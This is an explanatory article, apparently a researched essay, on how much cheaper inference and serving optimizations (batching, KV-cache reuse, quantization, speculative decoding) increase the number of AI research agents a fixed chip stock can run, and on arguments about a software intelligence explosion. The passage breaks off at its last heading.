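# Cheaper inference and the number of AI research agents

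## How many AI agents a fixed stock of chips can run

Inference means running an AI model to produce output, after training has created the model. Every chatbot answer and every step of an automated coding session is inference, and it occupies computer chips while it runs. Companies that develop AI models now use some of their inference for their own research. They run AI research agents, which are copies of a model that use tools such as a terminal and a code editor to carry out research or engineering tasks over many steps. These agents can work on lowering the cost of inference, among other tasks.

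If the same output took half as much chip time, a developer could run twice as many agents on the chips it already has. Would that double its research staff, and could the larger staff halve the chip time again and keep doing so? Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, has written that digital workers concentrated on AI research would speed up AI progress, which would in turn increase the number of digital workers. Writers on the subject call this feedback a software intelligence explosion when it sustains its own acceleration while the number of chips and of human researchers stays fixed.

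Real developers keep buying chips. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Holding the stock fixed is a simplification that separates the effect of better software from the effect of more hardware.

### What a developer does with its chips

An AI developer's research agents share its stock of chips with three other uses. Some chips serve customers, both chatbot users and businesses that pay for access to the models. Others are used for training, in long runs that produce the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a finished model. Researchers also need chips for experiments to test ideas, often through trial training runs whose models are never released. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's total stock in the autumn of 2025 was equal to about 1.1 million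 H100s (an NVIDIA chip that analysts use as a common unit), with around 44% used for inference and the rest for training and experiments. Epoch did not split the 44% between customers and research agents.

Serving customers and running research agents both use inference, so a more efficient way of running models frees chips from both. Training and experiments benefit only to the extent that they involve running a model. The developer decides how to use the freed chips, and running more agents is only one option.

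### The counting formula

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words and average roughly three quarters of an English word. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A model's context is the text it can draw on as it writes. For an agent, the context consists of the instructions, the files it has opened, the output of its tools and its own earlier reasoning, and it grows as the task goes on.

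A chip normally works for many agents at once. Its throughput is the number of tokens it produces per second across all of them, which is far more than any single agent receives. The number of agents then follows from a division:

agents = (chips assigned × throughput per chip) ÷ tokens per second that one agent needs

A developer that assigns 10,000 chips to research agents can run 200,000 agents, or 20 per chip, if each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and each agent needs 50. The figure of 1,000 is a cautious round number. NVIDIA reports 10,000 tokens a second from one of its B200 chips at 50 tokens a second per user, but that result is for Llama 3.3 70B, a model of modest size, and for requests of a few thousand tokens. The largest models need more computation per token and agents use much longer contexts, both of which reduce throughput.

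The last term of the formula is an average over the whole session. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second but spends half its time waiting for a program to finish averages only 25 tokens a second, so the same chips could in principle run twice as many of these agents as agents that write without pausing.

Suppose the agents find an optimization that doubles throughput to 2,000 tokens a second per chip, and that a typical task takes 180,000 tokens, or an hour's output at 50 tokens a second. The developer can use the gain in several ways.

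| Use of the gain | Agents | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per task | Time per task | Tasks finished per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speedup | 200,000 | 50 | 180,000 | 1 hour | 200,000 |
| More copies | 400,000 | 50 | 180,000 | 1 hour | 400,000 |
| Faster copies | 200,000 | 100 | 180,000 | 30 minutes | 400,000 |
| Longer thinking | 200,000 | 100 | 360,000 | 1 hour | 200,000 |

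More copies and faster copies finish the same number of tasks per hour, but they are not equally useful. Extra copies help with work that divides into independent pieces, such as trying a hundred variants of a program. When each step depends on the result of the last, only faster copies finish the work sooner. Speed is also harder to increase than the number of copies. A chip reaches its highest throughput when it handles many requests together, each of them fairly slowly, so running every agent at 100 tokens a second usually reduces total throughput. The row for faster copies is therefore optimistic. Longer thinking doesn't increase the number of finished tasks, so it helps only if the additional tokens lead to better work.

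The number of agents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing their speed and which model they use. For example, *Compute Forecast*, part of AI 2027's detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company at the end of 2027 will run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI, each at 50 times human thinking speed, on 6% of its compute and mostly on specialized inference chips. Those copies would do as much thinking as 50 million running at human speed. That figure depends on how human speed is defined, which the forecast sets at 10 words a second and Epoch AI at a little over 6.

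The developer can also move chips between uses, which can matter more than the speedup itself. Suppose customers use 40% of the chips and research agents use 5%, and each chip becomes able to do twice as much inference. If customer demand stays the same, 20% of the chips become free. If the developer gives them all to the agents, the agents have five times as many chips and each chip runs twice as many agents, so the number of agents rises tenfold. But if lower prices double customer usage, customers free no chips and the number of agents only doubles. A developer that prefers to train a larger model could instead run the same number of agents on half their chips and use all the freed chips for training.

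### Memory as a second limit

The formula treats throughput as a fixed property of the chip, but for agents with long contexts, throughput also depends on memory. While an agent works, the chip stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in its context, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. This store, called the KV cache, takes up memory for as long as the agent's context stays on the chip.

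*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on the hardware needs of agents, observes that in practice a chip generating tokens can fall well short of both its maximum arithmetic speed and the maximum rate at which it can move data to and from memory. This happens when its memory is full and it cannot take on enough requests to keep it busy. The usual model of chip performance does not cover this case, because it assumes that one of those two rates is the limit.

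In the worked example, suppose each chip has 100 gigabytes left after holding its share of the model's weights, and each agent's context fills 10 gigabytes. Each chip then has room for 10 agents instead of the 20 in the first calculation, and the developer's total drops from 200,000 to 100,000. Doubling the speed of the arithmetic might make those agents faster, but it would not make room for more. Only an optimization that reduces the memory per agent or moves contexts elsewhere would do that.

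Usage data suggest that agents often reread text they have already processed. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* covers figures from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. In August 2026, agents on OpenRouter accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for humans, on a seven-day average. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, which the model had already processed. Rereading text from the cache takes much less computation than processing it again, but the cache still needs memory. The data cover only OpenRouter and come through one of its investors. If other platforms are similar, token counts overstate how much new work agents do and give little idea of how much memory they occupy.

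Agent counts based on memory and those based on arithmetic have also begun to diverge. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, a standard yardstick for AI chips, grew only 2.6 times. According to a Russian news account, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Li's index rates a chip by how many requests it can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. By that measure, one GB300, from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, equals eight older H200s. The index models what the hardware could do, and when Epoch checked it against an actual model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput.

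A more direct method is to add agents to a system until it slows down. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis does this with recordings of real coding sessions, counting how many agents a system can support while still meeting set standards for each agent's speed and wait for a first token. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 systems support up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 when both run DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model. This is a vendor's best case, and it measures agents per unit of power, whereas Li's factor of eight is per chip. The requests also average about 27,000 tokens, roughly a tenth of the context in Li's index, so each agent is a much lighter load than one of Li's.

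### Published counts

This way of counting AI workers comes from earlier blog and forum posts, mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually anything a human professional can. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. Tom Davidson later estimated that OpenAI could run around 300,000 copies of GPT-4. Forum writers then generalized the method, estimating the size of the first AGI population by dividing the compute available by the compute that one AGI needs.

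In October 2025, Epoch AI applied the division to a model already in use, OpenAI's GPT-5. It first estimated the number of tokens per day. OpenAI's inference chips, equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, could perform about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day after allowing for low utilization. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch multiplied about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for business customers, which gave 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of about 19 trillion.

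The harder step was deciding how many tokens equal one worker. Epoch first used the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens equal the work of 80 million people. But a GPT-5 token may not accomplish as much as a token of human thought, so Epoch also used software tasks from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on work that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of work would then take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

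The estimate rises to tens of millions of workers if GPT-5's tokens are as good as human ones, or if it works at the efficient end of the METR range. Epoch was unwilling to rely on either conversion alone, so it combined them into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. These estimates apply only to tasks that GPT-5 can do, and Epoch said explicitly that OpenAI could not take over the jobs of 7 million people.

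Epoch also tried an older approach, which divides a company's compute by the computing power of a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs nearly 10²⁰ in a day, and OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would support only about 100,000 workers. That is about 70 times below the median. (Epoch writes that it is 500 times smaller, which does not match its own two figures.) The result is lower because the brain method assumes far more computation per worker. On Epoch's assumptions, GPT-5 can produce the 240,000 tokens of a human working day with roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ to 14 × 10¹⁶ operations, between 600 and 3,600 times fewer than a brain performs in 24 hours. The brain method counts everything a brain does, including whatever is not needed for a task such as debugging a program. It also relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power that Epoch concedes is uncertain.

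A year later, Epoch AI estimated the number of agents from hardware supply. Li and Bye (2026) summarize the method in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip, currently limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Epoch therefore used projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 to estimate the number of chips, in GB300 equivalents, and multiplied that by the number of agents one GB300 can run. Li and Bye define an agent as a single session that runs without stopping, on a model of the class that powers coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The result is 33 to 171 million concurrent agents on frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, which lists the full report as "How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?"

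Li and Bye convert that into the working hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, since an agent can run all 168 hours of a week and an employee works about 40. The conversion doesn't account for the amount or quality of work an agent does in an hour.

The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, which is 11 to 58 times the frontier figure. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents this estimate as the upper bound.

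### From all agents to research agents

Much of the gap between 7 million and 171 million comes from differences in scope and units, not efficiency. The first is a count for one company in 2025, and the second covers memory shipped worldwide over three years. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* put the number of GB200 and GB300 chips at 3.4 million by the end of 2025, only about 40% of the world's AI computing supply at the time. A worker in the 2025 count is a quantity of tokens equal to a person's daily output, while an agent in the 2026 count is an open session. Neither unit converts cleanly into the other, and the two totals are not points on one growth curve.

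The later count is also an upper limit. Epoch AI warns in its estimates of memory shipments that chips are deployed some time after they ship, and that some may never run. Demand is uncertain too. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the capacity earned revenue at current prices, AI companies would take in between $2.6 and $5.3 trillion a year, whereas the companies' current growth points to roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Chips without paying customers might go to research agents, though Li and Bye do not make that argument.

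These totals cover every kind of work, and research is a small part of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so they averaged at most a tenth each. If a developer held a tenth of the hardware in the 2026 count and gave research agents 6% of that, the share in the AI 2027 forecast, the 33 to 171 million would fall to between 200,000 and 1 million. Both shares come from other settings, so the result is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. It is still large compared with the human workforce, since Epoch AI estimates that all the frontier developers together employ around 10,000 people, many of whom are not researchers. But the result is a number of open sessions, and each session may be doing the work of a researcher, or a fraction of it, or waiting for an experiment to finish.

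## How serving optimizations raise the number of agents per chip

A chip's throughput depends heavily on the serving software, which controls how the chip divides its time and memory among requests. Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov report in *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, made the open model Kimi K2.5 three times faster within weeks of launching it. Some of the methods behind such gains reduce arithmetic, while others reduce memory use or the time spent moving data, so the value of each depends on which of these limits the server.

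### Prefill and decode

A model handles each request in two stages. During prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel and stores the results in the KV cache. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights and the request's cache from memory for every token.

Epoch AI calculated how long prefill and decode take for Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. At 4 bits each, the weights fill 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second. For a batch of 100 requests, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, prefill takes about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic but only 1 millisecond of data movement. In decode, reading the weights 1,000 times takes 868 milliseconds and reading the caches takes another 50, while the arithmetic takes at most 50. Arithmetic therefore limits prefill,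 while memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) limits decode. *AgentPerfBench* (2026), a suite of speed tests for agent workloads, reports that prefill performs 8 to 28 times as many operations per byte moved as decode does.

Coding agents have very long inputs and short outputs. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 350,000 model calls from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. In the median call, the model reread about 119,000 tokens from the cache, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. Across all calls, 95.7% of the input came from the cache. The sample is small and comes mostly from one research group, but these developers were building and testing computer systems, which is close to what a research agent does. *TripleKV* (2026) cites a similar range, 84.6 to 99.5%, for agents whose server has enough room for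 their caches, and Tom's Hardware mentions a consultancy whose own agents got 96% of their input from the cache.

Without a cache, the chip would have to prefill almost 120,000 tokens to write 214 for the median call in these traces. With the cache, it prefills 875, about 137 times fewer. But the cache has to be stored between calls. Although cached tokens cost roughly a tenth as much as new input at the providers' list prices, they made up 59.5% of the estimated bill for these sessions, compared with 11.2% for output tokens.

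### Batching

A server that works on one request at a time reads all the weights for each token. Batching lets it read them once and compute the next token of every request in the batch. On Epoch's figures, the rack would produce about 1,150 tokens a second for one request and 109,000 a second across 100 requests.

The gain from adding requests ends at about 870, where the arithmetic for prefill and decode together takes as long as the data movement. Beyond that point, more requests only make each one slower. Epoch assumes that the server uses idle arithmetic capacity during decode to begin the next batch's prefill, a technique called chunked prefill. With 25,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000, the gain ends at 130 requests. Epoch's calculation treats every request as new, but when an agent's context is cached, the server skips most of the prefill and is more likely to run out of memory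 or bandwidth before arithmetic capacity.

Real servers also fall short of these figures. Epoch fitted its model to measured runs and found that the runs achieved about 65% of the chips' maximum arithmetic rate and 30% of their maximum bandwidth. The estimate for a rack, including speculative decoding, fell from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

Batching thus gives a developer more agents, each of them somewhat slower, and it needs memory for all their caches.

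### Paging and reusing the cache

Early servers reserved enough cache memory for the longest answer a request might produce, and much of that space stayed empty. PagedAttention, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2023, divides the cache into small blocks that can lie anywhere in memory. The server assigns new blocks only as the text grows, which leaves room for more requests. Agents that begin with the same instructions can also share the blocks for that text. PagedAttention adds some bookkeeping but does not change the model's output.

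Reusing the cache from one call to the next saves computation, but only if the next call reaches a machine that can access it. Cloudflare asked its heaviest internal users to label their requests by session so it could send each one to where its cache was. According to Chen and colleagues, the share of input tokens found in the cache at peak times rose from 60% to 80%, which halved the share that the chips had to process from scratch.

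Even in the *TraceLab* sessions, where the overall share of cache hits was high, cache misses caused 3.8 times as many tokens of prefill as new input did. Most of these misses happened because a person took a long time to reply and the server had discarded the cache by then. A research agent that works without a person in the loop avoids those pauses, but it still has to wait for its tools. *CacheWise* (2026), which also draws on Claude Code sessions, shows that these waits vary widely in length, so it is hard to predict how soon a server will need a cache again.

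While an agent waits for a tool, a server can move its cache to cheaper memory and give the space to another agent. Cloudflare extends its cache to solid-state drives. *TripleKV* predicts when a tool will finish and fetches the cache back into the server's main memory in advance. Zhu and colleagues found that tools took about 60% of the time agents spent on a request, and that calls longer than a minute made up 85% of tool time, so these long calls took about half of the total. If every cache left the chip during these calls and moving it took no time, the same memory could serve about twice as many agents. The actual gain would be smaller because transfers take time and the additional agents need bandwidth when they write.

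### Quantization

Models usually store and compute with 16-bit numbers, and quantization replaces these with shorter ones. In NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, each group of 16 neighboring numbers shares a scale. The server divides the numbers by the scale and rounds each to the nearest of the few values that 4 bits can express. Including the scales, each number takes a little over 4.5 bits.

The benefit depends on which numbers a developer quantizes. Quantizing the weights leaves more room for caches and reduces the time spent reading weights during decode, but it does little for prefill if the arithmetic still uses 16 bits. Prefill becomes faster when the developer also quantizes the activations, the intermediate values that the model multiplies by its weights. The chip can then multiply in 4 bits, which *ReSET* (2026) puts at about four times the 16-bit rate on an NVIDIA B200. Quantizing the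 KV cache makes room for more agents and reduces how much the chip reads for each token.

A hypothetical server has 1,600 gigabytes of memory. The model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits, and each agent's cache takes up 5, so 120 agents fit. At 4 bits the weights take up 500 gigabytes, which leaves room for 220 agents. Halving each agent's cache as well raises the number to 440.

The server must also read all this data fast enough. Suppose it has eight chips that each read 8 terabytes a second, as a GB200 does, for a total of 64 terabytes a second. With the memory full and every agent writing, the server reads 1,600 gigabytes each time the agents write one token each. That takes 25 milliseconds, so no agent can write faster than 40 tokens a second. If each agent needs 50 tokens a second, the server can read only 1,280 gigabytes per token, and bandwidth limits the number of agents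 before memory space does.

| Weights | Cache per agent | Agents that fit in memory | Agents that can write at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, 1,000 GB | 5 GB | 120 | 56 |
| 4-bit, 500 GB | 5 GB | 220 | 156 |
| 4-bit, 500 GB | 2.5 GB | 440 | 312 |

The last column assumes that all agents write at once. If 60% of them are waiting for tools, the server with 440 agents has to read only 176 caches per token. The server could then give each writing agent 68 tokens a second, and memory space would be the limit again.

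The example assumes that the chips reach their maximum bandwidth. At the 30% of maximum in Epoch's fit, the server could not read even the 4-bit weights 50 times a second. Developers can solve this by spreading a model over many more chips, which share the reading. The example also assumes that the weights take up most of the memory. Epoch's rack has 13.4 terabytes, so reducing a trillion weights from 8 bits to 4 would increase the room for caches by only about 4%. On a system of that size, quantizing the cache affects the number of agents much more than quantizing the weights does.

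Tang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Jet-QSparse*, tested a 4-bit KV cache. A KV cache holds keys, which the model compares with the current token to find out which earlier tokens matter, and values, which it then combines. Their method stores both in 4 bits and scores every key, but reads values only from the blocks of 128 tokens with the highest scores. On one GB300 chip, two Qwen models had room for 2.58 and 2.76 times as many tokens as with a 16-bit cache. These gains were below the ideal 3.46 because the server also needs memory for other purposes. With 48 or 64 requests of 128,000 tokens each, throughput roughly doubled.

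The gain was smaller for a model with 2.4 trillion parameters on 32 chips. Room for tokens grew 2.8 times, but throughput grew only 1.49 times because other computation and communication between chips took up most of the time.

### Speculative decoding

At small batch sizes, the chip's arithmetic units are idle for most of the decode stage. Speculative decoding uses them to produce several tokens for each reading of the weights. A small draft model, or an extra module in the main model, proposes the next few tokens. The full model checks them all in one pass and accepts those before the first one that fails. It replaces the failed token with its own, and drafting resumes. This preserves the quality of the full model's output. Speculative decoding suits agents well because much of what they write is predictable. Chen and colleagues point to tool calls, which always have a name and a description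 in the same format.

The gain from speculative decoding depends on the batch size. Suppose reading the weights and caches takes 25 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one token per request takes 5 milliseconds. Checking four tokens per request raises the arithmetic to 20 milliseconds, which still fits within the reading time. If the model accepts three tokens on average, each agent generates text three times as fast. On a fuller server, the arithmetic for one token per request might take 20 milliseconds. Checking four tokens would then take 80 milliseconds, or about 27 for each accepted token, which is slightly slower than the 25 milliseconds per token without drafts.

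Tests with agents show the same decline. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested a coding agent running on the small model Qwen3-8B. EAGLE-3, a widely used drafting method, made the agent more than 2.5 times as fast when the server handled one request at a time, but speculative decoding was slower than ordinary decoding when the server handled more than 32 at once. *Speculative Decoding* (2026), which studies performance under realistic loads, also finds that the relative gain shrinks as batches grow, and shrinks more for larger models.

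The batch size at which speculative decoding stops helping depends on the method and the model. The method in *ChainFlow* (2026) checks 33 positions per request, and its speedup fell from 1.85 with one request to 0.94 with eight and 0.45 with 128. EAGLE-3 and another method, which check fewer positions, kept speedups above 1 throughout the same test. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a small part of the weights, so the server does little arithmetic for each byte it reads. *SPEED-Bench* (2026) argues that speculative decoding can therefore help such models even at large batches. Epoch estimates that speculative decoding triples the decode throughput of Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model, at a fixed batch size. Overall throughput rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2 because prefill does not benefit.

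Batching and speculative decoding both use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, as *Scaling LLM Speculative Decoding* (2025) points out. A developer can use that capacity to run more agents or to run agents faster, but a server that already runs as many agents as its arithmetic capacity allows has little left for speculative decoding.

### Separating prefill from decode

When the same chips handle both prefill and decoding, one agent's long prefill can delay decoding for all the others. *Prorsa* (2026) measured this in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Chips running DeepSeek-V3.2 were idle 36 to 60% of the time, mainly because a single prefill could stop every decode batch.

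The remedy is to give each stage its own chips and send the finished cache from one group to the other. After Cloudflare made this change, its 90th-percentile time per token, a measure of the slower responses, fell from about 100 milliseconds to between 20 and 30, with the same number of chips and more requests. The agents became faster and their speed steadier, but this figure does not show how many more agents the chips could serve.

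The effect on throughput can be small. *PEARL* (2026) compared the two arrangements on 16 chips, using tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs to fix. Separation raised throughput by 9.7% with 32 tasks in a batch and by 1.4% with 80, but shared chips had 6.1% higher throughput with 96. Moving caches takes time, and dividing the chips into two groups can leave one group overloaded while the other has spare capacity.

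Agents make these transfers more frequent because each tool result starts a new call. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) tests having the decode chips process the short new inputs themselves. Commercial providers seem to face a similar tradeoff. In the *TraceLab* records, Claude and GPT-5.5 usually reprocessed a long output as new input instead of reading it from the cache. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the providers do this to avoid copying caches back from the decode chips.

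### Faster kernels, and why gains do not simply multiply

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Better kernels keep the arithmetic units busy and move less data. FlashAttention (2022) computes attention in pieces that fit into the chip's fastest memory, so the chip never writes the full table of attention scores to its main memory. Faster kernels take engineering work to write and usually leave the model's answers almost unchanged. Their speed and correctness are also easy to test automatically, which makes writing them a good task for AI agents.

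How much a faster operation speeds up the whole server depends on the share of total time that operation took before. At long contexts, the attention kernel of Tang and colleagues ran about two to four times as fast as the standard 16-bit one, but in the 2.4-trillion-parameter model, attention took only 15 to 21% of the time in each decode step. If an operation takes 20% of the time and becomes four times as fast, the whole step takes 85% as long, a speedup of 1.18. The measured speedups for that model were between 1.07 and 1.22.

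A developer therefore cannot simply multiply the published speedups of different methods. In the memory example, the gains do multiply: smaller weights increase the number of agents by a factor of 1.83, and smaller caches double it again, for a total of 3.67. But once bandwidth or arithmetic becomes the limit instead of memory space, saving more memory adds no more agents. Published figures also measure different things, such as the speed of one request, the time for prefill alone, or the output of a full server. Only gains in full-server output translate directly into more agents.

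### Whether quantized agents finish as many tasks

Quantization can make a model's answers worse, and agents may be especially sensitive to this. Each step builds on earlier ones, so a wrong edit or tool call can spoil everything after it. If quantization added a 0.1% chance of an irreparable mistake to every step, an agent would finish about 10% fewer 100-step tasks.

*Mix-Quant* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found losses of about this size. The paper tested four open models, each in three settings: at 16 bits, with 4-bit weights and activations throughout, and with 4 bits for prefill only. The table gives average scores from three runs on τ²-bench, where an agent uses tools to help a simulated customer.

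| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit prefill only | 4-bit throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.1% | 28.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.7% | 81.9% | 76.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 64.6% | 60.6% | 57.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.5% | 72.8% | 70.7% |

Lu and colleagues attribute the difference between prefill and decode to how errors spread. The text is fixed during prefill, so an error only makes the stored results less precise. During decode, an error can change a token, which then affects every later token. Using 4 bits only for prefill made that stage up to three times as fast and avoided roughly two fifths to three quarters of the loss.

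In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark but quantized only the weights. They ran 456 attempts for each combination of model, precision and type of task. No score changed significantly, but the agents' behavior changed in some cases. When Gemma-4-31B handled telecom support at 4 bits, failed tool calls rose from 1.45 to 3.64 per attempt and total tool calls from 7.3 to 9.4, while the score only fell from 66.7% to 65.4%. The agent made the same mistakes more often, and the benchmark allows ten failed calls before it stops an attempt. Jang and colleagues calculate that a limit of two would widen the gap in score between the versions from 1.3 points to 16.7.

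Quantization hardly affected the two Qwen-3.6 models, which rarely made such mistakes at 16 bits. The Gemma model's error rate at 4 bits was 1.3 to 2 times its 16-bit rate in every part of the conversation, and the effect did not grow as the conversation went on. This suggests that longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail but do not increase the harm quantization does at each step.

Coding tests gave similar results. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 115 programming problems, three times each, and let them run their code up to five times per problem. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits caused no statistically significant loss, although the largest model's score fell from 13.9% to around 11%. The smallest model solved about as many problems as before, but with one of the two 4-bit methods it needed extra steps to do so. At 16 bits it solved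 17 problems without running its code and 10 after running it. With that 4-bit method, it solved none without running its code and 25 after running it.

Large models tend to lose less from quantization. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, gives a loss from NVFP4 of 0.6 points for its model with 375 billion parameters and 1.1 points for the one with 32 billion. A different 4-bit format lowered the scores of its two smallest models by more than 5 points. Tang and colleagues, who quantized the cache rather than the weights, detected no loss on SWE-bench or on Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, as long as the model read enough blocks. However, their main comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least about 2.5 points on SWE-bench and 6 to 9 points on Terminal-Bench.

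Dong and colleagues got a less favorable result in 2025 when they tested compressed models on twelve agent tasks. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), 4-bit quantization reduced the models' performance by 1 to 3% on tool use and 10 to 15% on realistic applications.

A developer with a large model and carefully chosen 4-bit formats can probably expect losses near the low end of these results. But these tests use tasks that are short compared with a research project, and none covers agents that work for days.

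The developer cares about the cost per completed task, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. In the telecom test, the Gemma model took 16.4 turns per attempt at 16 bits and 17.9 at 4 bits. Dividing by the success rates gives 24.5 turns per completed task at 16 bits and 27.5 at 4 bits. If quantization halves the cost of a turn (an assumption, since the test didn't measure cost), the developer completes 1.8 times as many tasks for the same money, rather than twice as many. With a limit of two failed calls, the success rates would drop to about 57% at 16 bits and 40% at 4 bits. If attempts still took as many turns, the developer would then complete only 1.3 times as many tasks for the same money.

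Average token use can also hide a few very long attempts. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two of its open models, compares 4-bit and 16-bit versions on Terminal-Bench. The 4-bit version used 0.2% more tokens on completed attempts but 15.7% more across all attempts. The report attributes the difference to a small share of attempts that each used about 700,000 tokens without finishing.

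These calculations assume that someone can tell which attempts failed. A benchmark includes answers to check against, but in research a subtle error may go unnoticed and mislead later work, so a small drop in accuracy can do more harm than these calculations show.

### Time that faster decoding does not shorten

Agents spend much of their time waiting for tools to finish. In the *TraceLab* sessions, text generation took about 41% of the time on a request, so doubling its speed would shorten the average request by about a fifth.

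Research agents often wait even longer because their tools include experiments. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), agents tried to improve AI systems by training models, and waiting for training and grading took 35 to 95% of the elapsed time. It took 66% in a run by GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models. In the automated research projects of *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), experiments took 67 to 83% of the time. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent worked on image-recognition models for ten weeks, and training or waiting in a queue for chips took about 90% of that time. When waiting takes 80% of a project, doubling the agent's speed saves only 10% of the total time.

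Some research involves much less waiting. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an agent improved programs that play simple social games. Each set of simulations took 15 to 30 seconds, and text generation by a language model took up 86 to 97% of evaluation time. Faster decoding would speed up most of that work.

The agents in *Athanor* (2026), a system that researched training methods for 104 hours, used no tokens while they waited for results. The inference chips can serve other agents during these waits, provided that the waiting agents' caches do not fill the memory. But each additional agent would also start experiments, and chip time already made up most of that project's $11,800 cost.

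## The case that cheaper inference works like population growth

Human research staff grows slowly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. An AI developer can add researchers by copying a model, so the number it can run depends only on its chips and the chip time each copy needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that at current rates the "AI population" could grow about 25-fold a year, with a factor of 10 from cheaper inference multiplied by 2.5 from additional chips. With a fixed stock of chips, only the factor of 10 would apply, and it is probably too high because it is based on falling prices, which partly reflect better hardware.

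A much lower rate would still matter. Suppose agents can do any research task but at first do only 1% as much research as humans. Human effort grows 4% a year, and better software alone makes the agents 2.5 times as numerous every year. The agents overtake the humans after a little more than five years. In the following year, total research labor grows by 77%, and its growth rate then climbs toward 150% a year.

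The AI staff might also be large from the start. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that training a model takes far more computation than running a copy of it. A company with enough chips to train a frontier model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. They also consider the possibility that the first AI able to do all of AI research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of a human expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, though efficiency gains would later raise that number.

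In April 2025, AI 2027 forecast about 1 million copies of an AI agent running at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. Its quarterly table gives lower figures for the last quarter of that year, with 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, or about 32 times human speed. In that table, the agents' total output grows 3.7-fold between the first quarter and the last, but the chips assigned to them grow 2.5-fold, so output per chip rises only about 1.5-fold. The larger projected change is in the model, which shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion while becoming far more capable. Cheaper tokens account for a fairly small part of the research boom in this forecast.

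In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) describe better algorithms as equivalent to more hardware. They accept that the feedback loop could in theory keep raising the growth rate, but they call it a strong assumption that this would last, because friction in finite systems usually slows growth long before it becomes extreme.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fizzles

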